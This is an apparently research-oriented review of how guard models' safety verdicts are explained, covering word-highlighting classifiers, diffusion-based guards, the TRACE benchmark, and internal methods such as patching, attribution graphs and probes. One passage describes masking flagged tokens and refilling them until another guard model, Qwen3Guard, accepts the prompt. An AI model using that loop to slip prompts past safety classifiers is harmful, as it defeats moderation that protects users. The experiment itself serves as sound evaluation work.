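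The verdict head classifies a weighted average of all the lists, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The word head classifies each token as safe or unsafe. Neither head receives the other's output. A single run produces both results and takes about 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU for the largest version, which has 304 million parameters.

The word head needs training examples with marked words, which Islam and Surdeanu got from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model two leading questions about every prompt, why it is safe and why it is unsafe, and had it list the words responsible each time. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only if the model gave the correct verdict both times, which required it to contradict one of the questions.

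For the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", one answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The resulting label covers "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts in three datasets, and the remaining prompts trained only the verdict head.

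Asking opposed questions is a sensible way to filter out answers that merely follow the question, but it misses any mistake that GPT-4o-mini makes both times. GPT-4o-mini also marked the unsafe words before LEG was trained, so the labels can't show which words LEG's decisions depend on.

Training minimises a combined error:

L = L(verdict) / 2σ₁² + L(words) / 2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The model learns σ₁ and σ₂ during training. A larger σ gives that task less weight, and the logarithms keep the model from reducing both weights to almost nothing. Within each task, an ordinary classification error gets multiplied by

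1 + δ(1 − *p*)^γ

where *p* is the probability that LEG gave to the correct label, and γ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as *p* rises. For a word, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data. Suppose "kill" is unsafe in 90 of its 100 appearances. Then δ is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. If LEG gives the correct label "unsafe" a probability of only 0.3, and γ is 2, the error grows by a factor of 1.39. In "How to kill a computer process?" the correct label goes against the word's usual one, so δ is 0 and the error stays as it was.

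This addition helped only a little. The full formula beat classification errors alone in 22 of 36 comparisons: 17 of 24 on datasets that LEG hadn't trained on, and 5 of 12 on those it had. More importantly for the highlight, no part of the formula rewards the heads for relying on the same words.

### Testing LEG's highlights

On AEGIS2.0, a dataset of prompts with safety labels, LEG's highlights scored far better than post-hoc ones:

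| Method | Word F1, in % |
|---|---|
| LIME | 31.74 |
| SHAP | 45.94 |
| Word classifier without a verdict head | 69.53 |
| LEG | 79.60 |

The comparison with SHAP gives LEG an advantage. GPT-4o-mini produced the training and test labels by the same procedure, so LEG had been trained on thousands of examples similar to those in the test. LIME and SHAP used such labels only to tune a cut-off. They also explained a separate classifier, trained only on verdicts, which may base its decisions on different parts of the input than LEG does. The 34-point gap is therefore weak evidence about which highlights are more faithful.

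The word classifier is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels. LEG's ten-point lead suggests that training on verdicts helps a model find the marked words. But when both models were trained on ToxicChat0124, a set of real chatbot prompts, and tested on another dataset, WildGuardMix, the word classifier scored higher, 47.89 to 38.07.

Islam and Surdeanu also had one person mark 50 prompts from each dataset. These marks agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's labels (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55), partly because the person marked longer phrases such as "kill someone". Against the human marks for AEGIS2.0, LEG scored 66.11 and GPT-4o-mini, asked directly, scored 53.28, so LEG evidently learned to do more than imitate its teacher. They give no SHAP result on the human marks, which would have made the comparison less one-sided.

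To test faithfulness, they masked the words that the word head was most confident about and measured the verdict's F1 again:

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | 87.97 |
| Top 1 | 66.11 | 83.91 |
| Top 2 | 50.31 | 80.15 |
| Top 3 | 37.8 | 77.68 |

In each column, LEG was trained and tested on the same dataset. If precision had stayed the same, the fall on AEGIS2.0 would mean that the share of unsafe prompts LEG caught dropped from about 88% to 24%. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered the score by only ten points, perhaps because the prompts there contain more redundant evidence.

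Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful, but they report no control that masks randomly chosen words. In a short prompt, three masks can remove most of the text. Masking three of the four words in "How to kill someone?" would leave one word, which hardly any classifier could judge. Given the size of the fall on AEGIS2.0, the highlighted words very probably matter there, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of masking any three words.

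A second, even more informative control would be to mask the top words from the separate word classifier, which has no connection to LEG's verdict. If LEG's score fell just as far, the test would show only that alarming words matter to a safety classifier, not that the word head's choices reflect how LEG in particular reached its verdicts.

Suppose the forum classifier's developers add a word head and train it to mark insults. The shared transformer can record both the insult and the username "grimlock77". The verdict head can then rely on the username while the word head marks "idiot", and both can reach a low training error. The word F1 would be high, but masking "idiot" in that message would expose the problem because the verdict score would barely fall.

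Sharing a transformer makes such a split less likely, because training on words also changes the numbers that the verdict head uses. Results on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, give some evidence of this. The large LEG trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.4% for the same network without a word head. But for the middle-sized version, both rates were 5.6%.

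### Phrases quoted after the verdict

A general language model can write the verdict and then quote the words it considers unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-GUARD, which does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its teacher, an earlier model called ARBITER, writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, the best case for calling it unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces this written reasoning with 32 placeholder tokens after the prompt. It is trained so that its internal values at these tokens resemble the teacher's at the matching stage of reasoning.

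LR-GUARD generates its verdict before the phrases, and a language model produces each token from the ones before it, so the verdict can influence the phrases but not the reverse. The phrases may still be the right ones. The model is instructed to copy them without paraphrasing, but it may fail to do so, and a program still has to find them in the prompt.

LR-GUARD learned its phrases from LEG's labels, which makes their F1 scores comparable:

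| Training data | Test data | LEG | LR-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 79.60 | 77.65 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 75.83 | 78.23 |
| ToxicChat0124 | ToxicChat0124 | 65.99 | 65.69 |
| ToxicChat0124 | WildGuardMix | 38.07 | 62.18 |

The two are about equal on familiar data, but LR-GUARD did better in all six tests on unfamiliar data. The last row shows the most extreme of these. LR-GUARD is slower, taking about 70 milliseconds to reach a verdict and 505 to write the full answer with phrases.

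Islam and colleagues don't report testing the model with the quoted phrases masked. They did replace the numbers at the placeholder positions with numbers from a prompt with the opposite label, which generally lowered the model's confidence in the correct verdict. So the placeholders affect the verdict, but the test doesn't show that the quoted phrases do.

LR-GUARD can also turn the placeholders back into written reasoning on request. One annotator compared 100 of these reconstructions with ARBITER's reasoning and found that all three parts kept its meaning in 72 cases. In 15 cases, the reconstructed comparison reached a different conclusion from LR-GUARD's own verdict. Even where the conclusions match, the text imitates another model's reasoning, because training rewarded that.

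### Scoring text under two hypotheses

Instead of predicting a verdict from the text, a guard model can assume each verdict in turn and measure how well it predicts the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, do this with LLaDA-Guard. It uses a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides. The score is

*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

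and the model flags the text if *s* is above zero. To estimate each probability, it masks a random 15% of the tokens, adds up the log-probabilities of the original tokens in the gaps and scales the total to the length of the text. By default, it averages three such estimates per label.

Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 in its gap when the label is "unsafe" and 0.001 when it is "safe". The word then adds log(0.02 / 0.001), or about 3.0, to the score before scaling. If "you" is equally probable under both labels, it adds nothing. With no other evidence, *s* = 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 that the text is unsafe.

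Lek and colleagues compare two ways to find the tokens behind a verdict. One ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the verdict's position, and the other applies leave-one-out to *s*.

LLaDA-Guard suits leave-one-out because it normally works with masked text, so the gaps are less unusual as input than they would be for an ordinary classifier. But the method can still underrate redundant insults, and it is slow. Each score takes six runs, with three masks for each of two labels. Ranking the tokens of a 30-token prompt therefore takes 186 runs, because the full prompt and each of the 30 versions with one token masked need a score.

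To test the rankings, the researchers masked the top tokens and had LLaDA-Guard refill the gaps as if the prompt were safe. They repeated this until Qwen3Guard, another guard model, accepted the result or a budget ran out. In one case, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". These are the percentages of prompts converted with the largest budget:

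| Source of the ranking | XSTest | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, leave-one-out | 99.0 | 55.0 | 17.0 | 60.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 99.0 | 44.8 | 15.1 | 53.0 |
| WildGuard, attention | 98.0 | 45.6 | 12.8 | 52.1 |

The headline figure of 60.7% doesn't match the results for the three datasets, which average 57.0%. The averages for the other models in the same table are correct. Leave-one-out leads attention by either 4.0 or 7.7 points, depending on which figure is right, and nearly all of the lead comes from ToxicChat. The lead was clearer with the smallest budget, where leave-one-out scored 37.6% and attention scored 21.3%.

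The comparison of leave-one-out and attention on LLaDA-Guard is fair because only the ranking differs, and it favors leave-one-out. The conversion rate is harder to interpret because the study does not include a random ranking of tokens. LLaDA-Guard refills every gap with text it classifies as safe, which could make many prompts harmless wherever the gaps are.

The experiment counts a rewrite as successful when it passes Qwen3Guard, so it rewards finding the words that made a different guard flag the prompt. If LLaDA-Guard flagged a prompt because of a harmless username, a faithful ranking would put the username first, but replacing it wouldn't make the prompt pass Qwen3Guard. The experiment therefore measures whether the highlight is useful for repairing a prompt, and only indirectly whether it is faithful.

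Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, then asked guard models to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The cause of these extra flags is in the prompt, so highlighting part of the response can't show it.

### Classifiers that see only the selected text

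In all four designs, text outside the highlight can affect the verdict. Select-then-predict models, such as the two-part model of Lei and colleagues, restrict this by giving the classifier only the words that a selector has picked.

If the selector picks only "idiot" from "You idiot, you moron.", the classifier doesn't receive "moron". Editing the rest of the message can't change the decision unless it changes the selection.

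| Model | What the verdict is based on | Where the span comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | token labels, which depend on context | the same labels |
| LEG | average over all tokens | a separate word head |
| LR-GUARD | whole prompt and placeholders | phrases written after the verdict |
| LLaDA-Guard | whole text under two labels | masking tokens afterwards |
| Select-then-predict | selected words only | the selector, before the verdict |

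This is a stronger guarantee than the other models offer, but it covers only the last step. The selector reads the whole input, so its choice of span can carry information about text outside that span. Suppose it recognises abuse from a username, then picks a comma from abusive posts and a full stop from all others. The classifier can learn that a comma means abuse and be right every time. Its verdict does depend on the highlighted comma, but the highlight doesn't show the username that led the selector to pick it.

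Training the selector on human rationales discourages such codes, but it can produce the problem Jacovi and Goldberg describe, where the selector reacts to "Iran" but marks "disappointed". Some of the selected words may also contribute nothing to the decision, as in the beer reviews where Zhou and colleagues found uninformative articles among the selected words.

The classifier also has to receive the selected words as text and process them from scratch. Once a transformer has read the full message, the numbers it computes for "idiot" may already reflect "moron" and the username. If a developer selects tokens at that stage and passes on their numbers, the classifier can also receive information from the unselected words.

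### The TRACE benchmark

The guard model LEG reaches a word F1 of 79.6% at finding evidence, while the best result in *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is only 11.7% to 14.9%, largely because the two studies measure different things.

TRACE starts from 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The unsafe ones cover nine kinds of risk and ten ways of attacking a model, and the safe ones come from real conversations. Four language models wrote out their reasoning and then answered the prompts. After discarding incomplete outputs, Wu and colleagues kept 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response.

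Three other language models then labeled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted evidence for their choice. The majority vote decided the final label. A quotation counted only if it came from a model that agreed with the majority and appeared word for word in the source text. When no quotation passed, human experts took over. The word-for-word check catches invented quotations but not real passages that are the wrong evidence.

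Of the 18 guard models tested, only four explain their verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best:

| Text judged | Verdict F1, in % | Evidence F1, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 88.27 | 11.68 |
| Reasoning | 84.26 | 14.88 |
| Response | 86.11 | 13.71 |

The evidence score is a token F1 between the guard model's explanation and the quoted evidence, and it ignores token order and position. Free-text explanations score poorly even when they are right.

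In a prompt that asks how to hide mace from airport security, the evidence might be "hide mace from airport security". The explanation "The user wants to smuggle a prohibited weapon past a checkpoint" identifies the problem but shares no words with the evidence, so it scores 0. A long explanation scores low even if it quotes the evidence exactly. A 60-word explanation that includes all five words scores 2 × 5 / (60 + 5), or about 15%, which is roughly the best result in the study. An explanation can also gain a little credit by accident if it shares common words such as "the" with the evidence.

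Safe texts add another difficulty. TRACE also includes evidence for safe labels, and 43% of its prompts are safe. No particular phrase makes a harmless question about cooking safe, so two reasonable choices of evidence may not overlap at all.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current guard models struggle to extract evidence. Their failure cases partly support this. In one, a model correctly flagged an unsafe text, but its explanation missed the unsafe passage. But the low averages reflect paraphrase, length and disagreement about what counts as evidence as well as such failures, and they don't show how much each contributes.

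LEG's figure isn't directly comparable with these. LEG labels each word of a prompt as safe or unsafe, so it can't paraphrase or add words, and it was trained on labels made the same way as its test labels. The models in TRACE wrote free text and weren't trained on evidence labelled the way TRACE's was. The prompts also differ, and TRACE tested neither LEG nor LR-GUARD. A direct comparison would require each model to return exact words from the same prompts, with several people marking the correct ones.

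## How input attribution compares with attribution inside the model

Highlighting methods score the words a classifier reads, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability score parts of the many-layered calculation that turns those words into a verdict. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that both kinds of score come from the same few techniques, such as changing a word or an internal part and measuring the effect, or computing gradients. If so, internal methods should share many of the highlighting methods' weaknesses, and they also have some of their own.

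### What receives the score

An internal method can score a token's whole list of activations at some layer, a single number in that list (a neuron), or an attention head.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, which is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

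activations ≈ Σₖ (strength of feature *k*) × (direction of feature *k*)

Each entry is a feature, which people usually name by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A guard model might have one feature for insults and another for usernames. Researchers can also score the paths between components, for example from an "insult" feature to the verdict.

Feature names can be misleading. A feature that activates strongly on insults may have little effect on the classifier's decision, and Madsen and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders with different random starts produced different sets of features for the same model.

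### Patching

Activation patching measures the effect of one component by swapping in its value from another text. Suppose a classifier scores "You idiot, you moron." at 0.95 and "You baker, you sailor." at 0.10. A researcher runs both texts and stores the activations. Then the researcher runs the first text again, overwrites one activation with its value from the second text, and lets the later layers recalculate. If *a* is the original activation, δ is the difference between the two values and *M* is the output, the effect is

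Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

Leave-one-out masking is activation patching at the first layer, where the activation being replaced is a word's embedding. Both methods can miss redundant evidence. If either of two attention heads is enough to make the classifier flag a text, patching them one at a time will make both look unimportant.

Exact patching takes one run per component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 runs to test every head on one message, while masking each word of a 30-token message takes 30. Researchers therefore often use an estimate called attribution patching:

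Δ̂ = δ · ∂*M*/∂*a*

Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every component at once.

The formula is gradient times input applied to a hidden variable. If the replacement activation is zero, then δ = −*a* and the estimate is −*a* · ∂*M*/∂*a*. The minus sign appears because patching measures the effect of removing the activation, while gradient times input measures the contribution of its presence. If the replacement is nonzero, the formula measures the activation relative to that value instead of zero.

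Attribution patching is also subject to saturation, because its formula uses the local slope. Suppose one head adds 4 to the log-odds of the toy message. Removing that contribution by patching lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.26, a change of −0.69. The slope of the logistic function at 0.95 is only 0.0475, so attribution patching predicts a change of −4 × 0.0475 = −0.19.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for how the slope itself changes:

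Δ̂ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the output. In the example the correction is −0.34, so the estimate improves to −0.53. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score. Here it is about 1.8, and anything near or above 1 is a warning that the first estimate may be badly wrong.

Using the log-odds as the output would remove the error in this example, because the head's effect on the log-odds is exactly 4. Real networks, however, have other nonlinear steps between the head and the output. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the rest of the network, not the patched component, which explains why earlier corrections based on the component alone did poorly. Splitting the patch into five small steps and correcting each one reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

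Uncorrected errors can be large in either direction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with exact patching for connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

A compromise is to measure some components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt often share a sign, so shifting the estimates for all unmeasured components by the typical error helps. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many prompts of a factual task,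 corrections learned from other prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. Their tasks involved names, facts and grammar, not moderation. If the pattern carries over, an auditor who wants the average role of a head over thousands of flags will get much better estimates than a user who asks about one message.

### Attribution graphs

Patching scores a model's components one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues' method, the attribution graph, connects the components into a map from the input words to the output.

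The method starts with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Where an autoencoder rewrites activations, a transcoder learns to imitate what one of the network's processing blocks does to them, using a few features at a time. The researchers then fix the attention weights at the values they had on the prompt. With the weights fixed, features influence one another through simple weighted sums, and the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

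A(*s* → *t*) = (strength of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The values of the links into a feature add up to its input. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they have no incoming links. The graph starts at the token embeddings and the error nodes, and ends at the possible outputs.

To get from the graph back to words, one rescales the links and adds up the paths, much as CAGE does for generated reasoning. In this invented example, a guard model judges the toy message:

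| Node | Influence on it |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "hostile message" feature at the full stop: 1.00 |
| "Hostile message" feature at the full stop | "insult" feature at "idiot": 0.48; "insult" feature at "moron": 0.40; error: 0.12 |
| "Insult" feature at "moron" | the word "moron": 0.60; "insult" feature at "idiot": 0.40 |
| "Insult" feature at "idiot" | the word "idiot": 1.00 |

The word "idiot" contributes 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.64, "moron" contributes 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the error node contributes the remaining 0.12. A tool that highlighted the position of the last feature before the verdict would mark only the full stop.

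In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a small language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features for writing that word's first letter. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model directs its attention, which the method treats as fixed. The "not" in "not an idiot" might be missing from a guard model's graph for the same reason. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to show part of how the model directs its attention.

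The error nodes also limit how much a highlight can explain. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, 61% of the influence on the output came from input tokens and the rest from error nodes. Anyone presenting a highlight based on that graph should state that it leaves more than a third of the influence unexplained.

A graph describes the imitation of the model, so its links still need testing on the original. When the researchers switched off features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. This is high enough for the graph to help choose experiments, but too low for it to replace them. The differences between the imitation and the original grew considerably over several layers.

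Anyone can use the free library *circuit-tracer* to try the method on some open models, as long as the model already has trained transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### Probes that score every token

Probes are far simpler. A linear probe multiplies the activations at each token, *h*ᵢ, by a list of learned weights and turns the result into a probability:

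*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function. A probe produces a score at every position for almost no extra computation, so it looks like a ready-made highlighter.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations while a language model writes. They had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each entity on the web to produce the labels for training and testing, and these labels were fairly noisy. One person checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

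A whole entity often gets a label because of a small part of it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. Training therefore gradually shifts from rewarding correct scores on every token to rewarding a high score on at least one token of each invented entity. In testing, an entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers:

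| Method | AUC | Invented entities found |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

AUC is the probability that an invented entity scores higher than a real one. The last column uses the threshold that falsely flags 10% of real entities. Semantic entropy measures how much several generated answers differ in meaning. The best probe uses adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model, so it also changes the model it monitors. The researchers had to add a penalty to keep those changes small.

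Obeso and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for high-stakes use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network to catch more complex patterns. That may improve detection, but it makes the probe weaker evidence about why the model produced its output, because a more powerful probe can perform computations that the model itself doesn't.

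Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. This is convenient for monitoring, but a high score on another model's text can't explain why that model produced the error, since the probe never had access to that model's activations.

### Which word the probe is reading

A token can score high because of text elsewhere in the input. In most current language models, the activations at each token contain information from all earlier tokens, and in BERT they contain information from later ones too. Nothing is wrong with "02" by itself, so the probe can recognise the error only because the activations there also reflect whose birth the sentence is about.

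Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, measured how much information moves in this way. They found a single direction in the activations that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time when guessing would give 50%, those losses would be about 30 and 14 percentage points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been using sentiment information gathered there from other words.

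Now suppose that a probe for insults scores "moron" at 0.95 in the toy message. It may be responding to "moron", or it may still be picking up "idiot" from three tokens earlier. Changing one word at a time separates the two cases. The replacements should have the same number of tokens as the originals so that the positions still match:

| Text | Score at the last word if the probe reads "moron" | Score at the last word if it reads "idiot" |
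|---|---|---|
| You idiot, you moron. | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| You baker, you moron. | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| You idiot, you sailor. | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| You baker, you sailor. | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A real probe will probably fall in between. If it scores 0.95 in the first three rows, either insult alone is enough to produce that score, and a highlight on only "moron" is incomplete. The same four texts can also be used to test a high score on the full stop.

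This experiment identifies the words that drive the probe, but the classifier may ignore what the probe finds. To check, a researcher can run "You baker, you sailor." and paste in the activations that the full stop had in the original message. If the classifier's score rises from 0.10 to 0.80, those activations carried most of the evidence for the flag. Patching the intermediate layers shows where the evidence reaches the full stop. A patch at the first layer changes nothing because both texts have the same full stop, and a patch at the last layer always restores the whole score if the model computes its score from the final token.

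### Shapley values for internal features

Any attribution method can score features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing the features.

The study used GPT-2 Small, film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at the seventh layer. It trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict sentiment from the features, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution. It then strengthened the features in GPT-2 one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The comparison covers 116 features that were active often enough and had some weight in the linear probe.

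"Importance" in this table is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect. "Direction" also takes into account whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful":

| Predictor | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
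| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. All three attribution methods give identical scores for the linear probe. SHAP only weakly predicted which features mattered and did not predict their direction. The linear probe's weights, which need no extra computation, predicted direction far better.

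The formula for the linear probe suggests why. Averaged over many sentences, a feature's SHAP score is

weight × (average strength in the test sentences − average strength in the background sentences)

The test and background sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in a feature's average strength between them is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average strength of 0.28 in the test sentences and 0.30 in the background. Its score is 2 × (0.28 − 0.30) = −0.04, which is negative even though the feature pushes the probe towards "positive". The linear probe's poor direction result is therefore probably due more to the averaging than to Shapley values themselves.

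Scores for single sentences avoid this problem and are also what someone would use to explain a single flag. Their direction results were better but still weak, with correlations of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network among features active in the sentence.

The study's attribution scores explain the two predictors, while its interventions measure GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because people want to know about the language model. But SHAP could describe a predictor perfectly and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses the features differently. The results are therefore evidence against the combination of autoencoder, predictor and SHAP, and they don't show which of the three is at fault.

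The attribution methods agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects. For the neural network, correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. This weakens the suggestion by Kamp and colleagues that agreement between methods might serve as a cautious proxy for faithfulness.

### Models built to be explained

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, so that some of its explanations would be part of its calculation. They think explaining a finished model is the wrong starting point.

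In their sense, scores are faithful if they predict the effects of interventions that training has prepared the model for. They call a model inherently interpretable only if it also meets three other conditions. The scored parts must belong to the calculation that produces the output, the descriptions of those parts must be accurate, and the parts together must account for a stated share of the prediction.

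Steerling-8B meets the first of these by passing everything through a layer of concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next token *y* is then an exact sum:

score(*y*) = Σ (contributions of concepts) + remainder

About 33,000 of the concepts have names from an automatic labeling of the training data. Another set, three times as large, is unnamed and covers whatever the named concepts do not. At any position, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

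After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a person could read as words is smaller. A language model rated how well the named concepts matched the tokens they promote, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues estimate that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the loss in ability seems modest.

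Steerling-8B's more useful feature for highlights is its training to fill in masked tokens, which it shares with LLaDA-Guard. Deletion tests therefore give it input similar to what it was trained on.

The highlights are less well supported than the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces it, but Steerling-8B calculates integrated gradients from the mask to the token. In the toy message, each insult scores 0.05 under the first definition and 0.425 under the second. The integrated gradients calculation also uses embeddings partway between a mask and a word, which the model was not trained on. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests whether the token scores predict the effect of masking, although this would be easy to test on this model. Steerling-8B generates text rather than moderating it, so a guard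 model of this kind would need its own training and tests.

### Comparing the two levels

| | Attribution to words | Attribution inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which words affected the flag? | Which parts of the model carried the evidence, and by what route? |
| Access | Scores for masking, weights for gradients | Weights and activations, often a trained autoencoder or transcoder too |
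| Cost for one 30-token message | 31 runs for leave-one-out | Three passes for estimates, often thousands of runs for exact effects |
| Test by intervention | Edit the message and send it again | Change activations and run the model again |
| What a lay reader sees | Their own words | Numbered components, or features with names that someone assigned |

The row on testing omits an important difference between editing a message and editing an activation. A user could have written the edited message, so the classifier's response to it matters directly, whereas the edited activation may be a state that no message would ever produce. This is the same problem as strange gaps in edited text, but it is harder to notice. Patching in values from a real text helps, but combining one text's activation with the rest of another can still produce an unusual state.

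Attribution scores need testing before anyone treats them as causal, whether they are for the input or for parts of the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution, and that their results are causal only under assumptions people rarely state.

### When to look inside

Developers have the best reason to use both levels. Suppose editing messages has shown that the forum classifier relies on "grimlock77". The developers still don't know whether it has memorised one name or learned a general feature for accounts with a bad history. They could find out by looking for features that are active on the name and then checking which other names activate them. This would also give them a list of accounts to test with edited messages.

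Internal methods may also help when no short span is responsible. A classifier that penalises a dialect may react to small signs of it throughout a message, each with a tiny importance score. Those signs may combine into one feature inside the model. Zhang, Han and colleagues make a similar argument about bias, noting that input scores may show no reliance on a sensitive attribute while internal scores reveal neurons that encode it. Finding such a feature would not prove that the classifier relies on it, because a model can encode information without using it. The developers would need to remove the feature and see whether the flags change.

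The same approach could show whether LEG, the guard model that produces its verdict and highlights from separate output layers, uses the same evidence for both. If removing the information that the highlighting layer relies on left the verdict unchanged, the two layers would be using different evidence.

A user who contests a flag rarely needs attribution inside the model. If a service shows that replacing "grimlock77" with another name lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.20, the user can see that the decision depended on a name the rules don't prohibit. The complaint doesn't depend on which attention head carried the name's influence to the verdict. The user can also ask the service to repeat the experiment, or run it themselves if the service allows, whereas anyone without the weights has to take an internal explanation on trust.

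The main objection is that some flags can't be traced to a short span, as in the dialect example. Even then, the clearest evidence for a complaint would be two versions of the message, one in the dialect and one in standard English, that mean the same thing but get different verdicts. Developers might have got the idea for that comparison from an internal feature, but the complaint needs only the two texts and their verdicts.

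## Experiments with people who use the highlights

Deletion tests do not show whether a highlight helps a moderator, so experiments with people are needed to find out. These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: speed, accuracy, appropriate reliance on the classifier, and the ability to contest a decision. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), people rely on an AI appropriately if they agree with it when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

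Highlights can improve people's accuracy while making their reliance on the classifier worse. Suppose a moderator working alone judges 70 of 100 posts correctly and a classifier labels 80 correctly. If highlights lead the moderator to accept every label, accuracy rises to 80%, but the moderator now repeats all 20 of the classifier's mistakes.

### Toxic comments and an unreliable classifier

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed an experiment in which blind agreement couldn't pay off. They had 480 crowd workers read 48 Wikipedia comments each and guess what share of another group had called each comment toxic, choosing between four equal bands. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that the classifier got wrong, and it chose the right band for only 37.5%. Each row of the table describes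 80 workers:

| Help shown | Right band | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
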